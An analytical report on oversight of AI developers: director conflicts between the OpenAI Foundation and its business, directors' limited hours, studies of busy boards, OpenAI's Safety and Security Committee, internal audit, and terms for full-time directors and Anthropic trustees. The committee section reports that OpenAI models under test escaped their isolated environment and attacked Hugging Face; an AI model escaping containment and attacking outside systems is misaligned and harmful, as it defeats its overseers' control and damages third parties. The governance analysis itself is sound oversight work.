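The leading Delaware case on this problem is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of UOP and offered the other shareholders $21 a share for the rest. Two directors who sat on both companies' boards had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, concluding that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They didn't share the study with the rest of UOP's board, which accepted $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that their duty to Signal did not excuse withholding the study, and that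 the process had been unfair to UOP's minority shareholders. It also suggested that UOP could have appointed a committee of outside directors to negotiate with Signal at arm's length.

Recusal would be difficult at OpenAI. Every voting director of the Group also sits on the Foundation board, so if they all recused themselves from a negotiation with the Foundation, the Group would have nobody left to decide. The Foundation would have only Kolter and Christiano left to decide for it. Their observer seats at the Group help them understand its position but also expose them to its arguments. Outside lawyers and bankers could help, provided the Foundation hired them itself.

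A listing would make these choices more frequent and put more money at stake. Not For Private Gain estimated in September that the Foundation's stake in the Group is worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation might want to sell shares to pay for grants when the Group opposes a sale because it could lower the share price. The Group might want to issue new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage. The agreement with the California Attorney General protects the Foundation's control, for example by restricting the creation of other shares that can vote for directors. If the Group's bankers asked to loosen one of those protections, nine people would have to consider the request on behalf of both the Foundation and the Group.

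A strongly worded opinion piece in Fortune (2026) looks at the same conflict from the investors' side, predicting a legal reckoning between shareholder returns and charitable obligations, with ordinary investors bearing the cost. The piece is right about the position of the Group's directors, who could face a complaint from investors for giving the Foundation too much and from an attorney general for giving it too little.

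The overlap also affects how well the Foundation can supervise the Group from day to day. The Group must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any Foundation employee was dedicated to overseeing the Group, although the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations. The Foundation still had no chief executive of its own. Nine directors sit on both boards, so if they ask for more oversight staff for the Foundation, they must also find the money at the Group. If they ask for little, nobody at the Group has a reason to object.

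Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to describe times when the two loyalties conflicted and what the directors decided, and to say whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. The question about lawyers is especially important because a lawyer who works for the Group can't properly advise the Foundation on how to restrain it. Annual training can teach the nine directors to notice when the two boards' interests differ, but a director must serve on only one board to negotiate for it without also representing the other.

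## How much time other jobs leave for oversight

A director who never has to recuse herself may still lack the time to oversee a company properly. Surveys suggest that non-employee directors of listed American companies spend six to eight working weeks a year on each board, and OpenAI has reported a similar figure for its own directors. That is enough time to read the board papers and attend the meetings, but it leaves little for finding out what managers left out. At an AI company, that might be a worrying test result or a flaw in the test itself.

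### Hours in a working year

Spencer Stuart (2024), which recruits executives and directors, asked directors how long they spend on board work, including preparation, meetings, informal conversations and travel. American respondents reported an average of 242 hours a year for a public company and 148 for a private one. An earlier Spencer Stuart survey put the public company figure at 321 hours, but this came from follow-up questions that only 95 directors answered, about their most complex board. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) cites a National Association of Corporate Directors survey in which independent directors' time rose from under 250 to over 300 hours a year within a decade. In *Time Commitment*, a survey by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, most respondents estimated 20 to 40 days a year for an ordinary director and 40 to 60 for a chair, give or take 20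 days.

American charities must report each director's average weekly hours in their tax filings. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists three hours a week for every non-employee director, and its 2024 return lists five. The table compares these figures with a full-time year of 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours).

| Source | Hours a year | Share of a full-time year |
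|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart, private companies, 2024 | 148 | 7% |
| Spencer Stuart, public companies, 2024 | 242 | 12% |
| Sikora, independent directors | Over 300 | Over 14% |
| Spencer Stuart, public companies, earlier survey | 321 | 15% |
| Egon Zehnder, ordinary director | 160 to 320, at eight hours a day | 8% to 15% |
| Egon Zehnder, chair | 320 to 480, at eight hours a day | 15% to 23% |
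| OpenAI, 2023 | 156 | 7.5% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 260 | 12.5% |

OpenAI had eight non-employee directors at the end of 2024. At five hours a week each, they spent a total of 40 hours a week on it, about as much as one full-time employee. Adding one full-time director would have doubled the time that non-employees spent on oversight.

OpenAI's numbers look like estimates rather than records of time worked. The 2024 return lists the same five hours for Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, and Zico Kolter, who joined in August and chaired the Safety and Security Committee. The 2023 return lists three hours each for Reid Hoffman, who left in March, and Helen Toner, who helped dismiss Sam Altman in November and must have spent most of that week on it. Both returns also list no hours for these directors at related organisations, although those organisations paid all their fees in 2024. Some directors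 surely worked more hours than reported, and others may have worked fewer.

The job has also grown since then. The Foundation's return for 2025 became public in early December 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the return shows assets of about $167 billion, mostly shares in the business. The article doesn't mention directors' hours. A year earlier the Foundation had reported assets of $14.7 million. Its directors now oversee a very large grant programme as well as a much bigger AI company.

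Many part-time directors have little time to spare. Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, tracked 27 chief executives of large companies for three months each and found that they worked an average of 62.5 hours a week. At least four OpenAI directors (Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince) run companies, as does Anthropic director Vas Narasimhan. Five hours for another company's board would lengthen that week by 8%, which is manageable when nothing is going wrong. But average hours don't show whether a director will be free in an emergency. For example, a serious cyberattack that used an AI model could require Vince's full attention at his bank and at OpenAI on the same day.

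### Depending on managers for information

A director with little time gets most of her information from the executives she oversees. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives know much more about it, and they may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

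This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a lab tests whether a new model can help someone break into a computer network. Engineers run several hundred trials and discard the ones they judge faulty. Their team leader describes the results in ten pages, and a senior manager reduces these to two slides. Each person leaves out whatever seems unimportant. The board's safety committee receives the slides on Thursday for a release planned for the following Tuesday. A director with three free hours can ask whether the slides make sense, but she can't go through the discarded trials or find an engineer who disagreed with the conclusion. With three free weeks, she could probably do both.

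Managers also influence how directors spend the time they have. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% of directors said board meetings gave them enough time for the relevant topics. Yet several complained that management presentations took up much of the meeting time, and 41% wanted more discussion of AI. The share who had enough time may also be lower than 74%, because directors can't easily tell whether they had enough time for a problem nobody mentioned.

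Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. A director who was in the office every day would probably have heard about it beforehand. This is a good argument for full-time service, although management could also have kept part-time directors informed by emailing them before the launch.

Sikora warns, however, that directors' hours can rise only so far before people question their independence. A director who spends every day among the company's managers may learn more about its problems but also come to see them as the managers do.

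### What studies of busy directors found

Economists have tried to measure the effect of scarce time by counting board seats, usually calling a director with three or more "busy." This is a poor measure of the time available to someone with a demanding job. A bank's chief executive with one outside seat usually doesn't count as busy, while a retired executive with three seats does.

In *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (2003), Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard studied more than 3,000 American companies using data from 1995. They found no sign that directors with several board seats avoided committee work, or that their companies faced more lawsuits for securities fraud. They concluded that the evidence did not support limiting the number of seats a director can hold.

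Fich and Shivdasani (2006) reached a different conclusion in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* They followed 508 large American companies from 1989 to 1995 and compared those with busy boards, where most outside directors held three or more board seats, with the rest. The companies with busy boards were less profitable, and their market value was about 4% lower relative to the book value of their assets. They were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. In this respect, an independent but busy board behaved much like one dominated by insiders. This matters for AI companies, where an independent board is supposed to be able to dismiss the chief executive.

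Neither comparison can show by itself that busyness caused the difference. Ferris and colleagues found that directors of successful companies receive more offers of board seats, which would make busy directors look better than they are. Companies in difficulty might also recruit well-connected people, which would make busy directors look worse. Fich and Shivdasani partly addressed this by studying share prices. They found that a company's shares tended to rise when a busy director left and fall when one of its directors became busy by joining another board. However, directors choose when to join and leave boards, and investors may have been reacting to the reasons for those choices.

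The effect also seems to depend on what a company needs from its board. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, studied newly listed American companies, where busy directors were common, and found that those with busy boards were worth more, other things being equal. Their explanation is that busy directors may be weaker monitors but give better advice, because they have experience and contacts that a young company lacks. The benefit extended to all but the most established companies and was smallest among the very large Forbes 500 firms, the kind Fich and Shivdasani had studied.

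Anthropic fits both descriptions, because it listed only in November 2026 but is already worth about as much as the largest companies in the world. Its managers may well want advice from people who have run global businesses. But the main reason to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a board majority was to check the company's commercial incentives, so the results from large companies seem the better guide.

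Two later studies looked for changes in workload that the directors had not chosen. *Distracted Directors* (2014), by Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, used the deaths of directors and chief executives. When a director dies, the surviving members of his committees have more work, and some of them also sit on other companies' boards. The researchers compared those companies with ones whose directors knew the dead person but didn't take on extra committee work. Share prices fell only in the first group, and they fell further when the affected director was already busy or had an important role. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of lost time, because directors in both groups had lost a colleague.

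*Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) examined what happened when directors lost a board seat because of a merger. A company that buys another often dismisses the other's entire board, so those directors lose a seat for reasons unrelated to their work elsewhere. Afterwards, the companies where they still served became more profitable and more valuable relative to their assets, and the directors were more likely to join committees there. Directors who lose a seat also lose contacts and information, so these improvements are the net effect of having more time and fewer connections.

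These two designs provide better evidence of causation than comparing busy and less busy boards. But they cover only certain directors and fairly small changes, such as going from three seats to two, and none of the directors gave up all other work.

A newer study, *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2019), looked for events that would distract a director, such as a serious illness or trouble at their main employer, rather than counting board seats. About a fifth of independent directors were significantly distracted in a typical year. They attended fewer board meetings and resigned more often. Companies with more of these directors lost value, made worse acquisitions and had lower-quality accounts. This is the most relevant of these studies to the boards of AI companies because it includes the pressure of a main job. One objection is that an event such as an industry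 slump could hurt both a director's employer and the company whose board they sit on, though this doesn't apply to illnesses.

Ljungqvist and Raff (2017) offer a reason for the mixed results in *Busy Directors*. A director who has to work harder on one board may learn something useful for another, for example if the two companies face similar risks. Ljungqvist and Raff found that directors monitored the second company more closely when the work overlapped and less closely when it didn't. By this reasoning, D'Angelo's work on chatbots at Quora could make his hours at OpenAI more productive, even though it is the source of his conflict of interest.

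The later studies make it likely that overloaded directors monitor less well, at least in established companies. But they mostly measure profits and share prices, and a safety committee may have to reduce both. If a director spent an extra month examining a model and persuaded the board to delay it, that could count as a failure by these measures. The studies' findings on attendance, committee work and the quality of accounts are more useful here because they reflect effort more directly. Even these findings don't show that a full-time director would notice a dangerous model sooner.

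### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The four publicly known members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Christiano) all have other work. OpenAI has not published the committee's hours, but audit committees offer a rough comparison. In the earlier Spencer Stuart survey, 43% of public company directors spent at least six hours a month on audit committee work, and 18% spent ten or more. If all four members of OpenAI's committee spent ten hours a month, they would have a total of 40 hours, or one person's working week, to follow the safety of every major model at a company with thousands of employees.

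The committee has nonetheless had some effect. OpenAI created it in May 2024. According to OpenAI's return for that year, the committee spent 90 days on recommendations about governance, security, transparency, outside collaboration and safety frameworks, which the organisation adopted. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had also formally requested two delays and held up other releases by asking for information. Its part-time directors had evidently read enough to notice missing data and were willing to delay releases to get it.

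Two formal requests in about two years could mean that OpenAI usually brought the committee well-tested models, or that the members rarely had time to find a reason to object. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many models the committee reviewed, how long it had for each, and what OpenAI changed during the delays.

The effect of a time shortage also depends on what happens when the committee hasn't finished reviewing a release. The shortage mainly costs OpenAI money if the release must wait for the committee's approval, but it puts the public at risk if the release goes ahead unless the committee objects in time. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, so outsiders can't check which rule applies.

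In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had been told about earlier failures to isolate models or had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. As of December, it was not known to have published an account of what the committee knew beforehand.

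If the committee knew nothing, its members may have lacked information more than time. The committee's known interventions concern releases, but a model can cause harm during testing, well before release. A full-time director would have helped only if she could attend internal meetings or read incident reports without waiting for management to send them. If the committee did know, its members may have lacked the time to act on the warning, or they may have misjudged it. More hours would help with a lack of time but not necessarily with poor judgment.

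Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time directors, with no publicly known staff of its own, is equipped to oversee safety at OpenAI after so many incidents. But it rates OpenAI as compliant with the promise that the committee may require safety measures, citing Kolter's testimony. It rates OpenAI as only "potentially noncompliant" with the promise to supply the Foundation with staff and resources, because the agreement governing this support is not public. OpenAI may be lending staff to the committee without announcing it.

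Taylor came closest to giving a reply from OpenAI at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said that it was a grantmaking organisation and that the public benefit corporation did the research and ensured safety. This is a fair answer about research, since a second laboratory at the Foundation would make little sense. But the Foundation's committee exists to check the corporation's safety work, so it needs people who can examine that work, even if they do no research of their own.

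In May 2024 OpenAI said that it would consult outside experts to support the committee, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. That September it said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The experts give the committee some independent advice, but it still depends on briefings from the people whose decisions it reviews.

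The main publicly known change since the criticism is Christiano's arrival in September 2026. He can question technical results in ways few directors could, which should help the committee get more done in its limited hours. But he is also a part-time member, and as of December 2026, OpenAI was not known to have announced any dedicated staff for the committee.

### Whether staff or internal auditors could do the work

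Ten full-time specialists on staff would work 20,800 hours a year, ten times as many as one full-time director. At $500,000 each, they would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion in grant commitments that TMTPost reports the Foundation approved over eight months. The Foundation can easily afford this, but it might struggle to find ten qualified people who don't want to work for an AI developer.

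These staff could read the full test results, attend the meetings where engineers discuss them, and tell the directors which questions to ask. They could also cover more subjects than any one director is likely to know well, such as biology, computer security and the behaviour of models that act on their own. Staff on loan from OpenAI's business would eventually return to the managers they had been checking, so it would be safer for the Foundation to hire the staff itself, and for the committee to choose their head and set that person's pay.

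Schuett explains the distinct role of internal audit through the Three Lines Model, a common way for companies to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models. The second would be specialists who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe enough to release, and the head of internal audit would tell it whether the method behind that conclusion is reliable.

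Schuett suggests that such a team could examine how an AI developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, or sit in on discussions of the results to challenge convenient interpretations. It could interview staff and read internal documents to check whether the company follows its published safety framework. It could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security, and receive reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

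Internal audit would give directors a source of information that management doesn't control, which is much of what a full-time director is supposed to provide. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But that evidence comes mostly from ordinary companies, where auditors can test the accounts against established standards. AI developers are still working out how to test for many dangerous abilities, so an auditor might confirm that staff had followed a procedure without being able to tell whether the procedure worked.

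Schuett also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the results depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. He warns of "assurance fatigue", when a board receives so many uncoordinated reports that it stops getting much from them. A part-time board would be especially prone to this.

A stock market listing might require OpenAI to create such a team. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, though they may hire an outside firm to provide it. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it, so Anthropic's listing there does not impose the requirement. Neither exchange requires the auditors to examine AI safety, so a company could satisfy the NYSE with a team that focused on financial controls.

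OpenAI's two boards complicate internal auditing. Internal auditors at the business would normally report to its own audit committee. Unless they also reported to Kolter's committee at the Foundation, their safety findings would go first to directors of the company they were auditing. Anthropic has only one board, so its auditors could report to both the audit committee and the safety and risk committee.

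Some companies have sought independent scrutiny from an ethics board, a separate group that advises on the effects of their products. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) concludes that reviewing a company's risk management might take too much time and specific expertise for part-time members to do it properly. It also warns that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the ethics board to catch mistakes. Both concerns apply to a part-time safety committee such as Kolter's. Engineers might test less carefully if they believed the committee was checking their tests in detail, when its members only had time to read the summaries.

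| Need | Full-time director | Committee staff | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through test results in detail | Possible for a few models, with the right expertise | Yes, across several subjects | Usually a sample |
| Learning what managers have not reported | Yes, with access to people and records | Yes, with the same access | Yes, this is a central part of the job |
| Being available in an emergency | Yes | Yes, but only to advise | Not its normal role |
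| Voting to delay a release | Yes | No | No |
| Main danger | Growing too close to management | Depending on the business for jobs | Checking procedures and missing new risks |

Staff and auditors can't vote, and they depend on directors to act on what they find. If a team of ten sent a part-time committee a hundred pages a week, the committee would again have to rely on summaries, though no longer ones written by the managers who wanted the release. A full-time director could read the longer reports, direct the staff day to day, and call the committee together when something could not wait for the next meeting.

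Hiring staff looks like the better first step for OpenAI, since it adds more hours and expertise than one director could and doesn't require anyone to give up another job. A full-time director would be most useful once those staff were in place. Without staff or a right to see the company's records, she would mostly have more time to study the slides the board already receives.

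## Writing the terms of a full-time, non-employee seat

A company that wants a full-time non-employee director has to write most of the terms itself. American law forbids a few second jobs, such as a seat on a competitor's board, but largely leaves the director's hours, salary, staff and later career to the company. These terms affect how independent she will be. For example, if the company bans other work and does nothing else, she no longer answers to an outside employer, but she may live entirely on pay from the company she oversees.

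### Proposals for professional directors

Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman (1991), in *Reinventing the Outside Director*, argued that directors independent of management still had little reason to work hard for shareholders. They wanted pension funds and other large investors to recruit professional directors and elect them to a minority of seats at many companies. Each professional would sit on about six boards and have no other job, so each company would get roughly two months of her year. If she lost one of six equally paid seats, she would lose only a sixth of her income. But the investors who chose her would have their own interests. Those who invested in an AI company might also own shares in its rivals, and few would choose a director for her willingness to delay a profitable model.

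In *The Case for Professional Boards* (2010), Robert Pozen, a veteran of the fund industry, proposed smaller, more expert boards, each with the chief executive and six independent directors, most of them with long experience in the company's industry. At the start of 2008, the year the government rescued Citigroup, only one of the bank's independent directors had ever worked at a financial firm. Pozen's directors would spend at least two days a month on the company besides regular meetings. That would raise the average in Spencer Stuart's survey from 242 hours a year to about 430, still only a fifth of a full-time job. Critics worry that such directors would start to manage the company. At an AI company, requiring industry experience would also bring in many people with ties to competitors.

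Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson (2014) went further in *Boards-R-Us*, proposing that a company be allowed to hire a firm to act as its board, as it hires a firm of auditors. The firm could assign a security specialist to one decision and an accountant to the next. Delaware would first have to change its law, which requires directors to be human beings. But the firm would want to keep its contract, so it might avoid annoying the managers who could urge shareholders to replace it. A firm that knew enough about AI would probably also work for several competitors.

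*Board 3.0* (2019), by Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, is the closest of these proposals to a full-time seat. They think ordinary directors have too little information, staff and motivation to question a company's strategy. They would add a few directors who work more like those at companies owned by private equity firms, with much more time, their own analysts and large rewards in long-term shares. One objection is that this creates two classes of director, and the part-timers may defer to the better-informed ones. The rewards are also wrong for safety work, since they would pay the director to raise the share price. An AI company could give these directors analysts without paying them in shares.

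Proposals for AI companies have focused more on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust than on its board. In an online debate, one critic argued that the Trust's choices for the board were unlikely to provide serious oversight, partly because none would serve full-time. The critic called for at least one full-time trustee with technical knowledge, who would spend much of the week talking to employees and outside experts, and for the Trust to hire full-time staff. Under this proposal, one of Anthropic's alignment researchers, who work on making AI behave as people intend, would also report directly to the Trust, ideally as its employee and without Anthropic shares.

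A defender of the Trust answered that its trustees already receive reports on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before release, and that the Trust is a backstop, not a second management team. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) adds that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety. These are real sources of information, but the company provides them, and a backstop needs its own way to find out when to act.

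The Trust can probably afford the staff. Financial Express reports that Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Trustees' fees for that period would have been about $1.5 million even with all five seats filled. The other $6.9 million would cover about 18 specialists at $500,000 a year over the same nine months, although legal and other costs may already take up much of it.

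### What Anthropic pays its directors and trustees

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for non-employee directors until September 2026. The figures below come from its prospectus, as Financial Express reports them.

| Position | Cash per year | Shares per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-employee director | $100,000 | $325,000 | $425,000 |
| Director who also chairs a committee | $130,000 | $325,000 | $455,000 |
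| Trustee | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Chair of the Trust | $425,000 | None | $425,000 |

The directors' annual share awards begin with the 2027 annual meeting. Trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay may not depend on the company's profits or actions.

The trustees' fee is generous for part-time work. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Richard Fontaine both run other organisations, and Anthropic describes Ben Bernanke as a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The fee works out to more than $1,300 an hour for a trustee who spends 300 hours a year on the job, and about $190 an hour for one who works a full-time year of 2,080 hours. Anthropic is already paying roughly what a full-time seat might cost. Someone who had to give up another salary might reasonably ask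 for more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Banning other work

A contract for a full-time seat has to settle eight main terms. Most of them remove one conflict and leave or create another.

| Term | Conflict it removes | Conflict or risk it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other work | Duty to another employer | Leaves investments; creates pay dependence |
| Sale of investments | Gains from rivals, customers and suppliers | Leaves family holdings, unless the term covers them |
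| Salary set and paid from outside management | Fear that managers will cut her pay | Creates dependence on whoever does pay |
| Cash instead of shares | Personal gain from a higher share price | Leaves the fear of losing the salary |
| One long term without renewal | Need to please whoever decides on renewal | Creates a risk that a poor director stays for years |
| Removal only for stated causes | Fear of dismissal after an unwelcome vote | Leaves pressure that stops short of dismissal |
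| Limits on later jobs | Hope of a better job at the company | Leaves hopes of jobs outside the limits; deters some candidates |
| Her own staff and access to records | Dependence on managers' summaries | Creates closeness to the people she oversees |

If a board wants the seat to remain a director's only job, the contract should ban other work, paid or unpaid, for as long as the director holds the seat, and list any exceptions, such as teaching one course a year. A director who starts full-time may later take other work. In November 2018 Tesla announced that Robyn Denholm would chair its board full-time, and she left her job as finance chief of Telstra, an Australian telephone company. In 2021, while still chairing Tesla, she became an operating partner at Blackbird, a venture capital firm.

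Fidji Simo went full-time at OpenAI in a different way. She joined the board in March 2024 while running Instacart, a grocery delivery company that had built one of the first plug-ins for ChatGPT. In 2025 she gave up that job, her main outside role, to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications. She then reported to Sam Altman, whom she had overseen as a director. A company that hires a director as an executive has to find someone else to do the overseeing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Simo left the company in July 2026 because of a chronic medical condition.

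### Selling investments: the case of Sam Altman

A ban on other work doesn't affect what a director owns. Running OpenAI has been Altman's main job since 2019, but he also has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He owned no direct stake in OpenAI, and his salary there was $66,000 in 2024. He therefore had much more to gain financially from the start-ups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI.

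One of Altman's largest investments is in Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants. He has been a shareholder since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. When Helion was raising money in early 2025, he asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to take part, even though it was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. He later proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Employees who studied the proposal doubted the technology, and some avoided the internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

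OpenAI turned down the investment but signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited this agreement to potential investors. Altman can therefore benefit from OpenAI's decisions even though OpenAI never bought a share.

Mint reports that Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion and that he left Helion's board in March 2026. He said the two companies were beginning to discuss a large partnership, which made it hard for him to sit on both boards. OpenAI's directors had already set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and strengthened their conflict-of-interest policy, though they never published the policy's details. The refusal suggests that these checks had some effect. But recusal didn't stop Altman from proposing the deal to people who worked for him, and leaving Helion's board didn't change his shareholding.

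By contrast, he sits on the board of Merge Labs, a start-up developing ways to connect brains to computers, but owns no equity in it, according to a spokesperson. OpenAI said in January that it was investing in the company. A full-time director's contract therefore needs both a ban on other work, which would end his role at Merge Labs but not his stake in Helion, and a rule about investments, which would end only the stake.

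The investment rule should cover holdings in competitors, large customers, suppliers and major investors in the company, and it should also apply to the director's spouse and any firm they control. Altman's husband, for example, had invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space through what is now the couple's family office, and Altman explored a deal for OpenAI to take control of Stoke. The director can keep broad index funds, since one company's success hardly changes their value.

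Private shares are hard to sell. Buyers may be scarce, the start-up may have to consent, and the director may owe a lot of tax. Federal officials can postpone capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict, but a company director can't. A blind trust, in which a manager trades without telling the owner, helps little if the director knows the trust still holds a stake nobody will buy. The company could give a new director a year to sell and require her to recuse herself in the meantime. It could also turn down a candidate whose holdings would affect too many decisions.

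Charitable holdings are easy to miss because the director doesn't profit from them. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, had 9,410 shares through stock awards before the listing, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. According to Financial Express, a donor-advised fund he set up (a charitable account from which he recommends grants) expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. If it bought them, a higher share price would give Hastings much more to donate.

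Shah, the chair of the Trust, has a similar interest. He will be one of the first managers of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, 5% would be worth $75 billion. Shah cannot own shares himself, but he will help give away money whose amount depends on the share price. That gives him a reason not to want expensive delays, though a weaker one than personal profit. Someone else could manage the fund to avoid this conflict.

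### Pay dependence

Suppose a bank executive earns $3 million a year, including $300,000 for serving on an AI company's board. Her pay dependence, the share of her income that comes from the company she oversees, is 10%. A second director serves full-time on the same board, and her $500,000 salary is her only income. Both are thinking of voting to delay a model, and each believes this would raise her chance of losing the seat by 20 percentage points.

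| | Bank executive | Full-time director |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from the AI company | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Total income | $3 million | $500,000 |
| Pay dependence | 10% | 100% |
| Expected loss from the vote, per year | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss as a share of total income | 2% | 20% |

The full-time director has ten times as much to lose relative to her income. Her savings also matter, since someone with $20 million in savings can afford to lose a salary. A part-time director can also depend heavily on the company. A retired director with $300,000 in board fees and a $100,000 pension gets 75% of her income from it. The bank executive has a different conflict if her bank is a large customer, because most of her income comes from a firm with an interest in the company's prices.

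A guaranteed salary would remove most of the full-time director's expected loss. If the company had to pay her to the end of her term even after removing her, the vote would cost her no pay until then. With three years left, the company would owe her $1.5 million, which it could set aside in advance. The guarantee should lapse if she breaks the ban on other work or hides an investment.

Managers should have no say in the salary, and directors can't simply set it for themselves. The board of Investors Bancorp, a New Jersey bank holding company, used a general pay plan to award its non-employee directors an average of more than $2 million each. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors who make such awards must prove them fair if shareholders sue, unless the shareholders approved the specific amounts or a fixed formula. An AI company could ask its shareholders to approve the full-time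 salary, with yearly rises tied to inflation.

A body other than the company could pay the salary. At Anthropic this might be the Trust, though Nasdaq would require the company to disclose the arrangement. At OpenAI it might be the Foundation. Neither body is financially separate from the business, because Anthropic funds the Trust and most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. But managers would find it harder to threaten the salary.

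Auditors have the same difficulty when the company they examine pays them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on AI companies. For directors, several developers could pay a fixed amount into a common fund, so that no single company could cut off the pay of a director it disliked. The developers would still have to agree on who runs the fund.

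### What research has found about pay, friendship and appointment

Paying directors can make them work harder. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008) found that directors at American companies were less likely to have attendance problems when meeting fees were higher, even though the fees averaged only about $1,000 per meeting. Attendance is a limited measure of effort, and a full-time director would presumably attend anyway.

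High pay may also make directors more agreeable. In *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald (2006) estimated what American companies would normally have paid their directors and chief executives from 1992 to 2001, given each company's size, complexity and other features. Companies that paid their directors more than the estimate also tended to overpay their chief executives, and they performed worse afterwards. The researchers suspected cronyism. Some companies may have paid more because the jobs were demanding in ways the estimates missed, but this would not easily explain the poor results.

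Denholm's pay at Tesla is an extreme case. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a suit over Elon Musk's pay, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the vast majority of her wealth came from her work as a Tesla director. In 2021 and 2022 she made about $280 million from stock options, which she called "life-changing." The court considered this when it examined her independence from Musk, and it described her approach to oversight as "lackadaisical." The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. In a separate case, Tesla's directors agreed in 2023, without admitting wrongdoing, to return about $735 million to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves. A fixed cash salary could not have grown as Denholm's options did, though a director might still fear losing it.

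Friendship can weaken oversight even when no money is involved. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, 2009) examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 for backgrounds that directors shared with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or a home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when these social ties also counted. Boards that were independent by both measures paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results. Shared backgrounds are a rough stand-in for friendship. A full-time director may share no background with the chief executive and still make friends at the company within a year, which is a good reason to limit her term.

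When a director joined the board also matters. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors who had joined after the current chief executive took office. As this share rose, chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. The pattern held for directors who counted as independent, presumably because they felt some loyalty to the chief executive they joined under. Successful chief executives stay longer and so see more directors arrive, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

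By this measure, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are "co-opted," because only Altman and Adam D'Angelo joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. This exaggerates Altman's influence, since Bret Taylor, for instance, joined as part of a settlement with the directors who had dismissed Altman. The measure is almost useless at Anthropic, because Dario Amodei has run the company since its founding. It is more useful there to ask who influences the Trust. Trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with the company," according to Anthropic, and loops points out that the Trust had signed an unpublished voting agreement that might affect which directors it elects.

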